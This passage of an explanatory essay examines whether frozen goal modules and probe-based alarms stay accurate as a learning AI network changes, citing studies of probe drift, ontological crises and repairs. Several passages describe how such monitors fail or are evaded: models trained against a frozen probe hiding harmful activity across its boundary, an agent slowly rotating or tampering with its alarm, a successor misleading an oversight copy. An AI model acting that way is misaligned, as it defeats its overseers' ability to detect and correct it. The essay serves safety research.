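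The remaining option is to learn the utility function from examples of good and bad states. The function is then u_θ(x), where x is a state and θ is a set of learned numbers, much like the weights of any other network. The agent's experience can change θ, so new examples can correct a misunderstanding after deployment, but an unlucky run of examples can also make the function drift.

This isn't a proof, and it has clear exceptions. In chess and Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a programmer can write down a goal that never needs revising. A programmer can also define many of LeCun's terms for robots, such as battery charge and the force on a joint, and the total a shop pays out in a day. Terms such as "unrequested refund" are harder to define. A programmer could count payments labelled as refunds, but the count would miss vouchers that an agent issued instead.

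A designer could also train the function first and then freeze θ, as in Byrnes's version of LeCun's proposal. This would keep the function from drifting, but it would also prevent later corrections, and the planner would still search for plans that exploit the function's errors.

Opinions differ on how bad the result would be. On the more hopeful view, a planner that exploits errors in a learned utility function mostly produces incoherent actions, because it is fitting noise, so the function's accuracy would limit the agent's effective power. On this view, a utility function learned by the same methods as the agent's other abilities should also generalise about as well as they do. Byrnes also expects strange and unpredictable motivations, but thinks they are more likely to add to an agent's reasons for seeking power than to reduce them. The answer probably depends on whether a plan can be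 competent even when the utility function scores it wrongly. The plan with a true cost of 50 could be competent or incoherent, since the error in its score doesn't show how well the agent would carry it out.

### Do the labels match the contents?

In the comments under the critique of LeCun, Byrnes explains why a separate critic would still be valuable. An engineer working on this kind of agent can assume that one data structure holds the world model and another holds the value function. Even if each consists of a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret, the engineer knows where it is stored, what it does and how training updates it. This allows interventions that would be impossible in a network without such divisions.

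A commenter answered that the labels are misleading. The actor and the critic will probably each contain some specialised knowledge of the world and some ability to plan. The actor may favour things that the critic doesn't score highly. Information about values and plans can also leak into the world model unless the designer prevents it. The commenter would therefore ignore the labels and study the architecture and the training methods.

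Byrnes replied that the ordinary names do no harm, because one could rename the reward function "function #5829" and still describe, step by step, how the agent would go wrong. Byrnes thought a full planner hidden inside the world model was unlikely in this kind of system, and that designers could guard against it. He saw the main danger as every part doing its job and the agent still carrying out a harmful plan. The commenter agreed that some of the hidden-planner scenarios were unlikely, but replied that training may fail in more ordinary ways, by leaving the critic with poor estimates or the actor pursuing something other than a high score from the critic.

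In the shop's planner, a change in the world model can have the same effect as a change of values. Suppose the world model starts to predict, with 80% confidence, that customers who ask about a parcel are really asking for their money back. A 15-euro refund then has only a 20% chance of counting as unrequested. Its expected guardrail penalty falls from 3 to 0.6, and the agent pays the refund, as if the configurator had cut the guardrail's weight to 0.2. An engineer who compared the guardrail with its original version would find no difference.

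Whether training would push a world model in that direction depends on which signals update it. Training it only to predict the next state doesn't reward it for making the agent's plans look better than they are. LeCun's paper, however, allows the gradient of the cost to flow back through the world model and perception for learning as well as for planning. If this gradient updated the world model's weights, training would favour predictions that give plans a low cost, whether or not those predictions were true. The designer could block this gradient and let only prediction errors update the world model, which resembles gradient routing.

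Separate structures help, as Byrnes argues, because a designer can block a signal only between parts whose locations are known. But as the commenter points out, a part's label does not guarantee what it contains. Freezing the cost module as an immutable core therefore protects only that module's share of the decision.

### What exists so far

By late 2026, researchers had built many of the parts. The agent in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) has a world model, an actor and a critic, each with its own parameters. *World Model for Energy Efficiency Maximization in Dynamic Metasurface Antennas* (2026) goes further in separating safety from the task. Its controller for an adjustable antenna has two critics, one that predicts future energy efficiency and another that predicts the future penalty for breaking safety constraints.

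LeCun's planner applies a hard-wired cost to the states it predicts. In these two systems, the world model instead learns to predict the rewards and, in the antenna controller, the safety costs too. This is the difference from LeCun's design that matters most for an immutable core, because the agents improve by practising in imagined futures that use these predictions. Freezing the original rule would keep the source of the signal fixed, but the agents would still practise on a learned copy of it.

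Byrnes's brain-like system is further from being built. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) still calls it hypothetical, and Byrnes says AI researchers have yet to invent the brain's algorithm. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026) presents brain-like AI as a qualitatively different generation from today's language models.

The difference comes partly from training. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that language models still get most of their power from imitating text, with reinforcement learning in a smaller role. When developers do use a reward function, it shapes the weights during training but is usually not kept afterward, so the deployed model has no separate component that scores outcomes. The model may well compare options as it reasons, but it uses the same weights that hold its knowledge.

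In his 2024 lecture, LeCun also gave a different reason for abandoning language models, which was that they cannot really reason or plan. That claim no longer holds, since agents built on such models now carry out long programming projects and prove difficult theorems. The argument for a separate cost module therefore has to be about control.

An engineer could try to add a fixed goal component to a language-model agent. The harness would prompt the model for several possible actions and a forecast of what each would lead to, score the forecasts with a fixed function, and carry out the action with the best score. The function could be a few lines of code that anyone can check. But scoring a refund, for example, would depend on whether the customer had requested it, and the function would have to get that information from the model's own forecast.

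## Whether a fixed component keeps its meaning as the network changes

A fixed function that scores a learning network's forecasts or internal activity can be called a reader. Examples are a frozen cost module and a probe that raises an alarm. Because the network keeps changing, a reader's scores can come to mean something else even though its formula stays the same.

Suppose a reader in the shop's agent is meant to raise an alarm whenever the agent is about to pay an unrequested refund. For simplicity, let the network's activity be two numbers. The reader is the vector (1, 0), and its reading is the dot product with the activity, which is just the first number. When the engineers built the reader, a clear case of an unrequested refund gave the activity (1, 0) and so a reading of 1. They set the alarm to go off for readings above 0.6. Later training turns the concept's direction by 60 degrees,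 so the same plan now gives the activity (0.5, 0.87) and a reading of 0.5. The alarm doesn't go off, even though the network still represents the unrequested refund as strongly as before, since the activity vector still has length 1.

An ordinary reply might contain a fifth as much of the concept. As the direction turns, the two readings change as follows:

| Turn | Unrequested refund | Ordinary reply |
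|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | −0.10 |

Below 90 degrees, the refund gets the higher reading, so an engineer who noticed the problem at 60 degrees could fix the alarm by lowering its threshold to 0.3. At 90 degrees no threshold works, and beyond that the refund gets the lower reading.

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

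Lee and colleagues found much the same pattern in the six chat models they fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. They applied their old probes for harmful requests, unchanged, at four depths after each of three training runs per model, for a total of 72 cases.

Lee and colleagues measured AUROC and accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It never fell below 0.75, and in 67 of the 72 cases it was higher than the AUROC of a classifier that saw only the words of the request. Accuracy is the share of requests that fall on the correct side of the threshold. Half the requests were harmful, so guessing would give 50%. With the old threshold, accuracy was 60% or less in 49 cases.

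The two results are compatible because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. If training lowers every score by the same amount, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same, but harmful requests can fall below the threshold. Accuracy tended to be lowest where the scores had moved furthest (rank correlation −0.80).

Lee and colleagues then recalibrated the probes on four of the models. They kept each probe's direction and moved its threshold to the 95th percentile of its scores for 100 harmless requests in the changed model, which should give about 5% false alarms. This needs no new examples of harm. Accuracy improved in many cases but fell in some, and it still ranged from 45% to 97%. In a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B with requests the probe had never seen, average accuracy rose from 60% to 71%, counting harmful and harmless requests equally. Recalibrating after a harmless fine-tune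 lowered accuracy slightly at every depth. Moving the threshold only partly repairs the probes, because training had also made the scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap more.

Ordinary model updates can cause the same problem. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version raised false alarms from 1% to 15%, while AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, fell by only 0.006. Moving to the next release of the chat model instead reduced the probe's detection of harmful requests from 74% to 37%, and again AUROC barely changed. False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell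 by half or more in one. Checking AUROC alone would not have revealed a problem in any of them.

The content of the training mattered too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data. At the worst layer in each case, the false-alarm rate ended at 1.6 times its target after training on general instructions and 21 times after training on safety data. Components that read a network's values may therefore be least reliable just after training related to those values.

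### When readers and steering directions survive

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested frozen probes in 2,520 combinations of model, topic, layer and update. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely rarely did any harm. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of those cases, compared with 43 to 54% after fine-tuning. The frequency of such drops also depended heavily on the topic, at 57% of cases for probes that detect private information but only 8% for probes concerned with refusal. When Duan trained fresh probes on some of the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still in the network but no longer in the place the old probe measured.

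The direction that represents a concept can also rotate substantially with little effect on a fixed probe that reads it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the main test. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation between the two groups, more than the 82 to 86% expected from the angle.

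The two-number network illustrates a possible reason. If training moves the concept from (1, 0) to (1, 1.73), the concept turns by 60 degrees, but its first number is still 1, so the reading stays the same. Movement at right angles to the reader doesn't change the reading. Tsatsos therefore advises measuring a probe's performance directly rather than inferring it from the angle, and recalibrating its threshold for each new set of data.

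Some stages of training hardly move a direction. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes fitted after three successive stages of post-training on OLMo models had directions less than four degrees apart (cosine similarities of at least 0.998). The base models' directions differed from these by about 34 degrees in the larger model and 44 in the smaller. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifts steadily during instruction tuning and shifts most early on. An agent that starts from a finished chat model may therefore avoid the largest shift, but Duan also started from finished chat models, and fine-tuning still damaged many of the probes.

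When a reader's performance falls, the score alone cannot show whether the reader is failing or the network's beliefs have changed. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, fitted probes that distinguish true statements from false ones, then fine-tuned the models on invented documents. In Qwen3-14B, the unchanged probes' AUROC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the training method. In Llama-3.3-70B it stayed at 0.82 or above. One method also left the Qwen model giving the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, so the probe may have been correctly reading a changed belief rather than reading the wrong place.

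Fixed components that write into a network, rather than read from it, have also kept working after some updates. A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) transferred mathematics steering vectors between the base, chat and mathematics versions of the same models, and most still gave some benefit. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), the original refusal direction still worked in a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on medical data, where it cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 31% to 4%. However, fine-tuning can change the layer where refusal is easiest to find, so engineers may have to apply the old direction at a different layer.

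A component written into a network can survive further training without keeping its effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into the weights of five models and then trained them further. The paper calls such steering "durable but not permanent". In some runs the steered behaviour reverted even though the edits to the weights persisted.

### A formula and what it refers to

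When a designer defines a goal over what a network has learned, the goal has the form U(φ(w)), where w is the state of the world, φ is the agent's way of representing that state, and U is the formula that scores the representation. The same state of the world gets a different score if either U or φ changes. In LeCun's design, U is the intrinsic cost and φ is the perception module. The objection that the cost module's inputs keep changing is therefore an objection to freezing U while φ can still change.

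An agent that chooses plans by its current goal, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, would have a reason to protect both. But learning about the world consists largely of changing φ, so an agent that refused to change φ in order to preserve its goal would also be unable to correct many of its mistakes.

Not every change in φ changes the goal in a way that a designer would mind. Suppose the shop's agent is meant to satisfy its customers and learns to distinguish sincere thanks from sarcasm. The goal still concerns the same customers, and the agent now applies it more accurately. The alarm that went silent after a turn of 60 degrees is different, because the unrequested refund was still there and the reader no longer detected it. A checksum on U cannot distinguish these cases, since U is the same in both.

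*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, by Peter de Blanc, describes a more severe version of this problem. If an agent replaces its ontology, which is its model of what exists in its environment, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The formula for temperature is unchanged, but the agent cannot evaluate it until someone specifies what should count as the movement of atoms.

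De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one. If T is the translation, the agent scores a new state s by U(T(s)). De Blanc chooses T and a translation in the opposite direction so that the two models match as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's result there and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as staying in the first model. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings.

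In a small test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best translation from ten runs of a search program was:

| New location | Old location |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
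| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Only the new right-hand end translates into the old one, so the agent goes there, as most people would expect. The translation would have worked less well if the agent had wanted to stand in location 2. It would now give a score of 1 to the new location 2 and about 0.5 to location 3, the middle of the corridor. The old goal never distinguished these possibilities, and it provides no basis for deciding whether 0.5 is the right score.

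De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

A concept whose direction turns is an easier problem than an ontological crisis, because the concept survives and the engineer only has to find it again. A crisis might arise in the shop if the model stopped treating refunds as a separate category and grouped them with vouchers, discounts and free replacements as compensation. No direction would then correspond exactly to an unrequested refund. *RefusalGuard* (2026) draws a similar distinction for refusal, between the network's activity moving away from a region and the region itself changing. Duan's fresh probes recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so the fine-tuning in those experiments seems to have moved concepts without destroying them. That is encouraging, but each model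 went through only a limited update, and a self-improving agent might keep learning for years.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to freeze the representations along with the reader. If the reader takes its input from layer 15, the designer can freeze every weight up to that layer, and the same context will always produce the same reading. This keeps the reader accurate but leaves the layers above free to learn, and in Lee and colleagues' layer-freezing experiment, training those layers taught the model to stop refusing. An alarm would still go off in such a model, but something outside the model would have to respond to it. The frozen layers also cannot form new concepts, so a reader built before the shop had vouchers might never recognise them properly.

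A designer could avoid that restriction by keeping a frozen copy of the whole original network, giving it the same text as the current one, and attaching the reader to the copy. This can nearly double the computation. The copy also shows only how the old network interprets the text, not what the new one is computing. If the copy can veto the agent's plans, a more capable successor might find ways to mislead it, and the copy might block improvements.

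A milder option is to restrict how the representations change. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* proposes constraining training so that the refusal direction stays close to its original position. *RefusalGuard* aims to confine most of the change caused by a new task to directions that do not affect refusal. In the two-number network, training could change only the second number, so the concept could move to (1, 1.73) but not to (0.5, 0.87). The agent can learn more this way than with frozen layers. But the designer has to know which directions to protect, and if a new task needs one of them, either the agent will learn the task less well or the reader will become less accurate.

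A fixed component can also read raw inputs, such as camera pixels or the amount of a payment, instead of the network's representations, because the format of raw inputs doesn't change as the network learns. The brainstem circuit that detects birds in Byrnes's account works roughly like this. De Blanc considers an agent whose goal is defined entirely over its sensor readings. This would avoid ontological crises, but he finds it unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and any signal is only a proxy for it. The agent may also be able to manipulate the signal. Raw inputs also can't directly show whether a customer wanted a refund, because no single number in them contains that information.

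Plain language lies between the two. The reader might check the agent's written plan or its message to the customer. As Duan notes, filters that work on text are easier to reuse across models, but they have no access to internal states before the model produces output. The agent may also come to use the same word for different things, or a new word for the same thing. If it starts writing "goodwill gesture" where it used to write "refund", a fixed list of words will miss the change. A frozen language model could recognise the paraphrase, but then the reader would itself be a large trained network. If the text is the agent's own account of its plan, the check is only as reliable as that account.

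Another approach uses fixed examples instead of fixed coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each new input by its angles to several hundred stored examples, called anchors. After an update, the changed network processes the anchors again, and the probe takes the new angles as input. Suppose an anchor has the activity (1, 0) and a new request has (0.8, 0.6), which puts them about 37 degrees apart. If training rotates all activity by 60 degrees, both vectors move, but the angle between them stays the same.

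Anchoring cancels a rotation that affects all representations equally, but not one that affects the request's representation without affecting the anchor's. Bakker and Louizos found that anchored probes degraded less after updates than standard ones. The anchored probes also transferred between separately trained models, keeping on average at least 85% of their performance above chance. There were exceptions, including properties that a probe trained on the new model could read easily but a transferred one could not.

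Engineers can also translate new activity back into the old coordinates, much as de Blanc translates new states into old ones. They run the same text, which doesn't need to be labeled as harmful or harmless, through both versions of the network and fit a map A that turns the new activity x′ into an approximation of the old. They then apply the frozen probe to A x′. In Duan's experiments, this repaired the ranking in all 111 cases that needed it. The method worked less well for thresholds in Shire and Kim's study. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 with another. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless requests controlled the false-alarm rate much better, bringing the average to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in the nine comparisons from the first part of their study.

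In all these repairs, the probe's reading depends on more than its original formula. An agent that could choose the map, the anchors or the stored requests could change what sets off the alarm without touching the probe. By Anderson's standard, all three would have to be as tamper-proof as the probe.

The remaining option is to retrain the reader whenever the network changes. This usually restores its performance and is especially important when the reader's score influences training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to lower a probe's harmfulness score. With a frozen probe, the score fell but the harmful behaviour largely persisted, because the models moved their activity to the other side of the probe's boundary. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, the behaviour improved, and newly trained probes could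 still detect harmfulness afterwards. A self-improving agent could put the same pressure on its alarm if it kept whichever changes set the alarm off least.

A retrained probe is no longer immutable, but the examples and the program used to train it can be. In that experiment, the researchers refitted the probe on the same labelled examples each time. The designer of the shop's alarm could likewise lock the fitting program and a set of conversations that people have labelled by whether they contain an unrequested refund. The labels would keep their meaning as long as people still agreed with them, but they would not cover kinds of refund that nobody had thought of when the set was made.

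### Immutability as a very low learning rate

Some defenders of designs like LeCun's reply that immutability is a matter of degree, and that an immutable module is one that learns very slowly. Engineers replace it between versions of the system, with care and oversight, while other parts learn from hour to hour. The designer can also slow down the world model, so that the critic, the tools for interpreting the network and people's understanding of it all have time to keep up. One version of the argument is that the most abstract parts of the world model should hardly change over any five-year period, because people need about that long to adjust to a new kind of mind.

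The two-number network supports part of this. If the concept turns by one degree a day, a frozen reader's output falls below its threshold of 0.6 on day 54. At a tenth of a degree a day, this happens on day 532, so slower learning only postpones the failure if nobody adjusts the reader. But if the operator refits the reader every 30 days, its output never drops below cos 30°, or about 0.87, even at one degree a day. The reader's accuracy therefore depends on how fast the network moves compared with how often someone corrects the reader, and a reader that is refitted every month can serve its original purpose better than one that never changes.

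Slowing changes to the network limits what the agent can learn. An agent whose abstract concepts barely change for five years can still pick up facts and skills, but it loses some of the improvement it was built for. It would also be hard to decide which concepts count as abstract, since training doesn't label them.

A single checksum can confirm that a component has not changed at all, whereas slow changes have to be measured and added up. If the agent's own updates could turn the reader by a hundredth of a degree in the same direction each night, no single change would look suspicious, but after ten years the reader would have turned by more than 36 degrees. The operator's monthly correction can be much larger and still be safer, because a person can check the corrected reader against the labelled conversations before accepting it.
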